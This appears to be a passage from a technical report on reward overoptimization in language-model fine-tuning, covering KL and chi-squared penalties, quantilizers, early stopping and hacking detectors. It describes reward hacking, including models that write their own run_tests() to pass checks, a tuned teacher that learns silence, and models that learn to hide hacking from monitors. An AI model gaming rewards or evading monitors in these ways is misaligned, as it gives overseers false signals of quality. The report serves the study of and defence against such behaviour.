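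Suppose the base model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. Raising the share of outputs that score above 1,000,000 to 0.01% adds about 150 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. The base model averages 1.5, and a 0.1-quantilizer averages only 3.2. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, raising the average by 100 points in the same way would require a KL divergence of about 100 nats.

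If true utility is light-tailed under the base model, its average cannot rise appreciably as the KL divergence goes to zero, even if the average reward does. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The theorem proves that models with high reward and almost no gain in true utility exist within any KL limit. It does not prove that training finds them, and they say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics.

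The KL penalty is effective when reward errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. If utility also has no upper limit, the optimum's true utility grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate it. They describe a reward that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet strong selection for high reward mostly finds mediocre outputs whose scores are inflated by error, so true utility stops growing.

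Filtering has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues also study keeping every output above a cutoff, as a quantilizer does. If the reward's error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the kept outputs falls back to the base model's as the cutoff rises. A ratio bound still caps the expected harm, but filtering very selectively on such a reward adds risk for almost no benefit.

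#### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text were roughly normally distributed, so they were light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text were light-tailed too.

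Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the paper also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The highest-scoring one beat Llama's average by only about 1.9 points, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by roughly 0.02 points, and its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats. A KL limit therefore restrains particular strings of gibberish, because their probabilities are extremely small. It does much less to restrain broad kinds of bad answer, such as those with invented sources, because many different strings share the flaw and their probabilities add up.

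Later evidence supports the finding for ordinary text but not for text found by searching for high rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small Qwen3 model to search for any token pattern, including nonsense, that a Skywork reward model scored highly. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a markedly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As the divergence grew, the Skywork score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The setup was artificial because the Skywork model received the answer without its prompt, but the result shows why a light tail on base-model samples is weak evidence about the outputs that optimization will find.

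The simplest remedy is to bound the reward, for example by clipping every score at a fixed maximum. Clipping is a problem when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues note that a capped reward would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. The cap must also apply to each output's score. If only the average reward is squashed, rare extreme outputs can still raise the underlying average, and the squashed reward then levels off while the penalty keeps pulling the model back toward the base model's utility. Clipping also does not fix a KL target, since the harmful outputs that reached 13% in the earlier example had a reward of only 1.

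### When the base model only imitates people

Language models learn most of their behavior by predicting what people write, so the base model imitates people the designers may trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that a tuned model can stay close to the base model and still behave very differently from those people. Because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the divergence between the tuned model and the people can be infinite even when the tuned model and the people each have a small divergence from the base model.

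Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it does something they never do. Training a predictor minimizes the divergence of the people from the predictor, which heavily penalizes missing something people do but only lightly penalizes adding something they don't.

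Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof goes as follows, with 30 bits as an invented figure:

1. Choose an event that has never happened and is simple to describe.
2. For each hypothesis about people, construct a twin that makes the same predictions until the event and predicts reward-maximizing behavior afterward.
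3. The twin's program needs extra code for the event, the reward and a search for a good plan. If this adds 30 bits, the twin has at least 2⁻³⁰ times the original's weight, or about one billionth.
4. Until the event happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes that ratio.
5. After the event, a model can therefore switch fully to reward-maximizing behavior at a KL divergence of at most 30 × ln 2, or 20.8 nats, however many actions follow.

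More human data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this reduction is extremely slow, and compare it to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

#### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The Mixtral-8x7B base model played the student and was also the reference model for the KL limit. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by another model. An unusual network design guaranteed that the KL divergence over a whole 256-token conversation stayed within 10 or 20 nats.

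The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often gave empty replies too, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came early, while the teacher was establishing this pattern. Continuing it added very little because the base model also predicted more silence. The 20-nat teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the base model's conversations better than the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time, and better than the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time.

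In longer conversations with the same limit on total KL divergence, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones for the 10-nat teacher and more frequent for the 20-nat teacher, although the divergence per token was lower. Behavior can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is low.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behavior that the imitator readily continued, but the run did not show that reward-maximizing plans are simple in general, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The KL limits were also loose compared with those of a mild loop, since a KL divergence of 10 nats implies a W of at least 22,000.

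#### What carries over to a quantilizer

A quantilizer built on the same base model inherits the imitation error but not the cheap switch to reward maximization. If the imitator gives a reward-maximizing plan a probability of one in a billion, a 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans can raise it to one in 100 million, whereas a 21-nat KL limit allows it to become certain. (As in Taylor's repeated games, quantilizing each action separately loses this protection.)

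The imitation error matters because the quantilizer's guarantee limits its expected harm to a multiple of the imitator's, not people's. If people never take some harmful action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it 10% of the time. No choice of W can guarantee a rate within a finite multiple of people's rate, because their rate is zero.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the base instead. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that still has enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability any of these hypotheses assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system requests help from a human. If the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses and the weight cutoff is low enough, then with high probability the imitator never makes an action more likely than the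 demonstrator does. Any KL limit relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the demonstrator.

The same inequality would restore the quantilizer's bound on expected cost. If p(x) is at most W times the pessimistic probability, it is also at most W times the demonstrator's probability, so the expected cost is at most W times the demonstrator's. (This step is an original extension of their result.) With a KL limit, pessimism removes the imitation error, but an action the demonstrator rarely takes can still become common.

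Nobody yet knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this approach where catastrophes are possible, since the ensemble might not include an important hypothesis. Another drawback is that the imitator has to ask for help, although they cite a proof that requests become rare over time.

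### The chi-squared penalty

Chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL divergence but weaker than a ratio bound. It is the average squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1 under the base model:

χ² = E_p0[(p/p0 − 1)²] = E_p[p/p0] − 1.

Like KL divergence, the second form averages over the trained model's outputs, but it averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. A ratio of 100 million therefore enters the average as 100 million instead of 18.4. The model that put 10% of its output on the one-in-a-billion event has a χ² of about 10 million, while a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 9.

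#### From chi-squared to expected cost

The increase in expected cost is E_p0[(p/p0 − 1)(c − c̄)], where c̄ is the base model's mean cost. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product, this gives

E_p[c] ≤ E_p0[c] + √(χ² × Var_p0(c)).

The guarantee depends on the variance of the cost under p0 as well as its mean. In the toy model, the invented source in answer A has a mean cost of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 1.99. One top-fifth round has a χ² of 4, so the χ² bound on expected damage is 4.18 points. The true expected damage is 1.0 points, which the ratio bound gives exactly.

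The difference is much larger for rare disasters. If a one-in-a-billion event loses a billion points, the mean loss is 1 point but the standard deviation is about 31,600. A ratio bound of 10 keeps the expected loss to 10 points, while a χ² limit of 9 allows about 95,000 and a KL limit of 2.30 nats allows about 130 million. The table shows how much each limit lets the probability of a rare event rise when the limit is just loose enough to admit every 0.1-quantilizer.

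| Base probability of the event | W ≤ 10 | χ² ≤ 9 | KL ≤ 2.30 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.30% | 20% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.0095% | 13% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000000001% | 0.0003% | 9.5% |

All three measures belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which Zhang and colleagues use to handle heavy tails. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order is ln W. The divergence never falls as the order rises. For a limit of ln W at order d, a short calculation shows that an event can reach at most

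(W × p0(E))^((d−1)/d).

With W = 10, order 4 holds the one-in-a-billion event to one in a million.

#### The optimum under a penalty

A penalty of β × χ²/2 toward the base model has the optimum

p(x)/p0(x) = max(0, r(x) − t)/β,

where the cutoff t makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average of max(0, r − t) under p0 must equal β, and it is at least m − t, where m is the base model's mean reward. Hence t is at least m − β, and

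W ≤ 1 + (R − m)/β.

Although a χ² limit alone leaves W unbounded, the optimum of a χ² penalty has a finite W that grows only linearly with the reward range. With rewards from 0 to 1, a β of 1/9 caps W at 10. If a flaw lets some output score 3, the cap rises to 28, compared with 1,000 for a KL penalty also set to cap W at 10. These figures assume a fixed anchor. If the anchor moves, the factors multiply from round to round, as they do for KL.

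In the toy model, the χ² penalty also falls between the KL penalty and the top-fifth filter. At W = 5, it reaches a mean proxy reward of 7.54, compared with 6.99 for the KL penalty and 8.08 for the filter. Zhang and colleagues show that at order d, the ratio is proportional to max(0, r − t) raised to the power 1/(d − 1). As d grows, this power approaches zero and the rule becomes a quantilizer, whose ratio is constant above the cutoff t and zero below it.

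#### Evidence from preference training

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add a χ² penalty to the KL penalty in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Their variant, χPO, does this by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio in DPO's objective with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that the optimal ratio is at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, compared with exp(R/β) for KL alone.

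The ratio also matters when the reward is learned from data. If a reward model has mean squared error ε² on answers from the base model, its average error on another model's answers is at most about √((1 + χ²) × ε²). KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. Huang and colleagues construct an example with two answers so rare that there is a real chance the data contain neither. If so, the learned reward may favor the wrong one. No value of β makes DPO perform well in this example, because any value large enough to control the error also prevents DPO from learning enough. χPO keeps the wrong answer's probability low at a β that still permits learning.

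Both methods were tested by training Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO perform equally well at DPO's usual setting, a β of 0.05 and one pass over the data. χPO does better when developers train too long or penalize too little, so it mainly reduces the harm from those mistakes. Part of the difference comes from penalty strength, because χPO adds a term to DPO's penalty at the same β.

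*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) extends the theory by adding numerical ratings to the preference pairs and combining χ² and KL penalties. The amount of data its method needs depends on how well the base model covers the answers of the comparison model, not those of every possible model.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves the same kind of guarantee for another method, PEPO. Both results concern average reward, not the probability of rare outputs.

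#### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the base model. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)],

with each gain measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the base model. In the toy model ρ is 0.66. After one top-fifth round, the theorem guarantees only that true value falls by no more than 0.65 points, when in fact it rises by 2.02. The bound also requires ρ, which developers can't estimate reliably if the important errors are too rare to appear in base-model samples. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

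Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings, with five runs each and the best coefficient for each penalty. For a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for true quality, the median true reward was 16.37 for the base model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, although the χ² runs were more consistent.

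In the other four settings, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. One task was to control a simulated patient's blood glucose. Penalizing changes in the choice of action at each step did not improve on the base policy, because slightly lower insulin doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the states and actions that the policy reached worked well with either divergence. The two approaches are equivalent for a model that answers one prompt at a time, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

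Zhang and colleagues tested higher orders on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They raised the size of each proxy reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10, which kept the ranking but made the tails heavier. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training continued. Under orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off. Orders 2 and 4 also prevented the decline in the token-search attack. But all the runs used β = 1, and a higher order penalizes the same change in the model more heavily, so some of the benefit may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

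## Stopping early on held-out measurements

Round limits, data mixing and KL penalties restrict how far the model can move, regardless of its quality. With early stopping, developers track quality directly during the loop, using a measure that the filter doesn't use. When that measure falls, they return to the best model so far.

### The procedure

1. Choose a measure that plays no part in filtering, such as human ratings, a stronger reward model or hidden tests.
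2. Set aside prompts on which no round will train.
3. Score the base model first, because it may turn out to be the best version.
4. After each round, save the model and score fresh answers to the held-out prompts.
5. Stop once the score falls by more than sampling error can explain, and return to the saved model that scored highest.

Hidden tests are a suitable held-out measurement for programming tasks, but they can miss some hacks. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a setting where the model was told in its prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution. The model could write that function itself, and it earned full reward by passing either the real tests or its own. The real tests expose solutions that pass only the model's own tests. But *SimHack* also counts an answer as a hack if its code works and its run_tests() would accept a useless solution.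 A score based only on the real tests would treat that answer as a success.

### Why quality peaks

The standard measurements of the peak come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy by best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The score from the 6-billion-parameter model, which they called the gold score, rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

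Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score was close to

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n, and
- d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the scores up to n = 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy does not produce a peak by itself, which fits what Kwa and colleagues found for light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall after the peak mainly to the proxy failing on outputs unlike its training data. Stronger selection picks such outputs more often.

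The best-of-n peak follows from setting the derivative, α − 2βd, to zero. It lies at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) By the earlier formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, the best n satisfies

ln n − (n−1)/n = (α/2β)².

The peak is at n = 147 if α is 4 times β, and at about n = 1,400 if α is 5 times β. A modest change in proxy quality can therefore change the best n, and with it W, by about a factor of ten.

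The formula also describes an exactly fitted loop, because T rounds of best-of-4 equal one round of best-of-4^T. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, so the highest possible gain is 1.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | W | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.639 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 0.996 |
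| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.953 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 0.876 |

A developer with perfect measurements would see quality fall in round five and return to round four, where W is 256. Round two already had 90% of round four's gain with a W of 16. Quality changes slowly near its peak while W keeps multiplying, so a rule that looks for the peak greatly increases W for very little extra quality. Without a separate cap, the developer can't know in advance what W will be when the loop stops. A better reward model can make this worse. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank as reward models grew, and for a given α, a smaller β puts the peak at a larger n.

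"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that, in its reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve the score at any given KL divergence. The paper warns that this result may depend on its training settings.

### What later studies found

The same rise and fall appears in many other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing, and scores on outside benchmarks eventually fell while the reward model's score kept rising.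 *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same curve for standard best-of-n, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in robot control, best-of-n picks overrated actions more often as n grows.

A peak isn't guaranteed, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. If the decline begins at the start, the best checkpoint is the base model.

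Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of true quality, average true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. A counterexample worked out for this section shows that the theorem is too broad. Suppose true quality is 1 for outputs in the bottom half of the proxy ranking and for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. Average quality is then 0.59 for a single sample, 0.37 for best-of-3, 0.71 for best-of-25 and 0.37 for best-of-100. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises. Otherwise, a developer who stops when quality first falls may miss a later, higher peak, losing quality but not safety.

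Their method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, needs no training run. Developers score a large batch of base-model answers with both the proxy and the trusted measure, then calculate the average true quality that best-of-n would give for each n. For an exactly fitted loop, the same calculation predicts true quality at every planned round. Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. It can't account for outputs too rare to appear in the batch.

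An earlier run is a poor guide to when the next one will go wrong. Deng and colleagues trained models on programming problems 325 times and recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. That step varied widely between runs of the same recipe, and models that hacked more often at the start did not always reach it sooner. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a small model, predicted the median step for a larger model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. The simulator is useful for planning, but each run still needs its own measurements because runs vary so much.

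Some failures worsen from the start of training, leaving no safe point at which to stop. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot trained on a learned visual reward handled the wrong object more often at every checkpoint as its KL divergence grew. The paper proposes labeling the initial model's attempts before training and rejecting the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. The learned reward led to more wrong-object failures than the true reward did in the studies where this check raised a flag, but not in the others.

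*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) modifies best-of-n so that there is no need to find the n at which performance peaks. The modified method approximates a quantilizer, which is the base distribution restricted to outputs above a reward threshold. Drawing more samples brings the result closer to that fixed target instead of increasing the selection pressure, so performance does not fall as n grows.

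### Automatic detectors

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for signals that a program can compute during training.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers and tries to keep only what predicts human preferences. They noticed that answers exploiting the reward landed far from the original model's answers in this compressed space. Their detector works in three steps:

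1. Compress a sample of the original model's answers and fit a multivariate normal distribution to them.
2. Compress the trained model's answers and measure how far each lies from the center of that distribution, allowing for its spread in each direction.
3. Flag an answer if the original distribution would produce one so distant less than 1% of the time, and report the share flagged.

That share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply when exploitation began. Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model. On both AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, a set of requests for assistance, GPT-4 judged the stopped model better than one trained without early stopping and one trained with a KL penalty. They had tuned the penalty over eight strengths, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

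The test covered only one language model and two datasets. The detector also learned from the same preference data as the reward model it monitored, so it may share that model's mistakes. GPT-4 identified the exploiting answers by checking for repetition, excessive caution and straying off topic. An answer that cites an invented source might show none of these and look ordinary in the compressed space.

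Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a simpler signal in *EvalStop*. Their program manages training jobs on shared computers, stops a job when its evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. They report that 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimizing, that it caught 99.3% of all overoptimizing jobs, and that it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy ones.

All of these figures come from simulated quality curves, with no language model involved. In 60% of the simulated feedback-training jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30, a pattern based on results from Gao and colleagues. In the other 40%, quality rose throughout. A rule that looks for falling scores should do well on data built this way, and its performance depended on how noisy the simulated evaluations were.

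| Standard deviation of evaluation noise | Stopped jobs that were overoptimizing | Overoptimizing jobs caught | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The trusted score was necessary. A rule that watched for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the bad jobs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the main missing test is one on real training records. In a loop with only a few rounds, waiting for the trusted score to fall twice means training two rounds past the peak. This wastes computation but does no lasting harm if the developers saved every model.

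### What a held-out average misses

#### Rare harms

An average over 1,000 answers will usually include no example of something that happens once in 100,000. Even if developers look specifically for harmful answers, they need very large samples. If the true rate is p, the chance that N independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/100,000, this falls to 5% at about N = 300,000, so developers need about 300,000 clean answers to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. If one answer turns out to be harmful, they need about 474,000 answers. If the graders overlook half of all harmful answers, the required sample size doubles.

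The developers would need about 300 million answers without the harm to check that a once-in-a-billion harm has become no more than ten times as likely. The result would also describe only the average over the tested prompts. A harm that arises on only one prompt in a thousand could occur in 1% of the answers to those prompts and still have an overall rate of one in 100,000.

Because selection compounds, a harm can go from undetectable to common in a few rounds. Suppose the top-scoring answers from the earlier example, which appear once in a million under the base model, each do 20 points of damage. With a top-tenth filter and no mixing, they make up 0.1% of output after three rounds, 1% after four and 10% after five, so the average damage is 0.02, 0.2 and 2 points respectively. An ordinary improvement of a few tenths of a point could hide the loss in round four, so the average might not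 fall until round five. Returning to the round-four model would still leave the harmful answers 10,000 times as common as in the base model. Reading individual answers helps, since a sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful answer in round three and ten in round four.

#### Errors shared with the filter

Held-out prompts do not help if the held-out measure misses the same flaws as the proxy. Suppose the raters in the toy model notice the invented source in answer A only one time in ten, so they deduct an average of 2 points instead of 20.

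| Rounds | Raters' average | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.23 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 7.98 | 7.08 |
| 2 | 8.63 | 4.13 |
| 3 | 7.50 | −10.50 |

The raters' scores peak at round two, so the developers return to the model from that round, which is worse than the one they started with. They followed the procedure correctly, but the measure detected the problem too late.

A larger reward model can make such mistakes too. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", while best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher. Their experiments define the gold score as the truth, so they don't measure any gap between that score and what people want.

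#### Repeated use

When developers choose the model with the highest held-out score, that score tends to overstate the model's quality. If ten equally good models each receive a score with a standard error of 0.06, the winner's score will be about 0.09 too high on average. This bias matters little for one short loop, but it matters more when a team reuses the same prompts to choose keep fractions, reward models and stopping points over many runs. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that analysts who keep adjusting their choices in response to a holdout set can end up fitting its random quirks. They proposed adding noise to the holdout result and reporting it only when it differs noticeably from the training result.

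That method controls sampling error but not flaws in the measure. Picking the best of m independent runs applies a best-of-m filter to whole models, so the chosen model can be up to m times as likely to have a given hidden defect as a single run would be. A simple precaution is to keep a second measure of a different kind and use it only once, on the final model.

Developers may also want to add a good detector to the reward. Baldo and colleagues propose a similar method, in which a language model reads the training answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. This allowed longer training and better final results. However, a measure that affects the reward is no longer held out, and Deng and colleagues note that models trained against a monitor may learn to hide their hacking from it.

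### A stopping rule with a proof

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives an early-stopping rule that requires a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can disagree, but no held-out scores during training.

For a model that answers a single prompt, the rule treats each reward as a vector with one entry per possible output, shifted so that its entries average zero. The disagreement is the angle between the two vectors. At 0 degrees the proxy and the true reward rank all models identically, and at 90 degrees they are unrelated. If the designers know that the angle is at most θ, and θ is below 90 degrees, they may continue as long as

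(proxy reward gained in the step) / (distance moved) ≥ sin θ × (length of the proxy vector).

The distance is the straight-line distance between the old and new lists of output probabilities. The left side is largest when the model moves in the proxy's direction. Once training pushes some probabilities to zero, they can't fall further, so the model has to turn away from that direction and gains less proxy reward per unit of distance. If the model moves at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward may be as large as φ + θ. The inequality checks that this sum is at most 90 degrees, in which case the step can't lower true quality.

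For agents that take many steps, the entries are instead how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. Karwowski and colleagues prove that no permitted step lowers the expected true reward, whichever reward within the angle is the true one. If the gain per unit of distance shrinks throughout training, the stopping point also has the best worst case of any point on the path. This guarantee is stronger than a held-out average because it covers rare harms that nobody has observed, provided they fit within the angle. But it applies only to the total reward, so one harm may still grow if other improvements outweigh it. It also doesn't set a value for W.

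The experiments used small simulated worlds, including grids, random environments with up to 512 states, and trees. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With the correct angle, the rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops too soon if the supplied limit on the angle is too high, and the outcome can be as bad as having no rule if the limit is too low.

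The condition is hard to meet in the toy model. By this report's own calculation, the rule permits the first top-fifth round only if θ is below 35 degrees, the second only below 9 degrees and the third only below 2 degrees. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is 91 degrees, so a developer who knew it would not run even the first round, although that round raises true quality by 2 points. The angle is so large because it weights every output equally, so answer A counts as much as answers that the base model gives 20 times as often. If the hidden harm were 5 points instead of 20, the angle would be 34 degrees.

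Weighting outputs by their base probability makes the rule less strict. The cosine of the angle is then the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base model, and the distance is the square root of the χ² divergence. For a step away from the base model, the rule becomes the condition under which Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees an improvement. In the toy example, the angle falls to 49 degrees, but the first round would satisfy the rule only if the angle were below 42 degrees.

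Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgments of the true reward. Either may work when someone can list every situation and action. A language model has too many possible answers to list, and the errors that matter most may lie in answers that no sample contains. Expert ratings can be used to estimate the angle on ordinary answers, but the proof needs an upper limit on the angle that holds for all possible answers, and nobody knows how to get one for a language model.

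## Measuring and enforcing the bound on the trained model

The values of W computed for round limits, data mixing and KL penalties assume that each round of fine-tuning reproduces its target distribution exactly. A real network uses the same weights for every answer, so training on the kept answers also changes the probability of answers that were discarded or never sampled. A loop that follows its planned settings can therefore still end above its computed W. Developers can check for this by comparing the final model's probabilities with the base model's, and can enforce a limit when they sample from the final model.

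### How training on one answer changes others

Fine-tuning moves the weights along the gradient of each kept answer's log-probability, which is the direction that raises it fastest. If another answer's gradient points a similar way, that answer becomes more likely too, even if it belongs to a different prompt. Call the dot product of the two gradients their overlap. Under small steps of reinforcement learning, the log-probability of an answer y changes at a rate equal to the average, over all training prompts, of

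Cov[r(y′), overlap(y, y′)],

where y′ ranges over the model's answers to the prompt. An answer therefore gains probability if it overlaps more with rewarded answers than with unrewarded ones.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that filtered fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful answers, gives each sample the same gradient direction as reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. The two methods differ only in how much weight they give each prompt.

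Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured the effect of shared weights in a network small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The network had about 100,000 parameters and multiplied pairs of digits from 2 to 9, which gave 64 prompts, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. For each prompt, the checker accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer but kept the total number of accepted errors constant.

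The baseline is the ideal filter, which multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor. With this filter, wrong answers would make up about 13% of accepted answers, the same share as in the base model. The table gives this share after real training, averaged over prompts and ten runs. The approximate figures are the base share plus the reported change.

| Training method | Wrong answer accepted on one prompt | Wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
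|---|---|---|
| Ideal filter | 13% | 13% |
| Adam optimizer, selected step size | 2.5% | 16% |
| Adam optimizer, next larger step size | about 3% | about 73% |
| GRPO | about 3% | about 80% |
| Plain gradient descent | 5.1% | 100% |

With shared weights, training suppressed errors that the reward filter accepted on few prompts and amplified errors that it accepted on most. This is because accepting a wrong answer on one prompt makes the model more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the network, the outcome no longer depended on how many prompts the error was accepted on.

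In the second Adam row, the wrong answer's average share is more than five times its base share, so on at least one prompt that answer must have become about five times as likely as exact fitting allows. A value of W computed from the filter would have been wrong by that factor.

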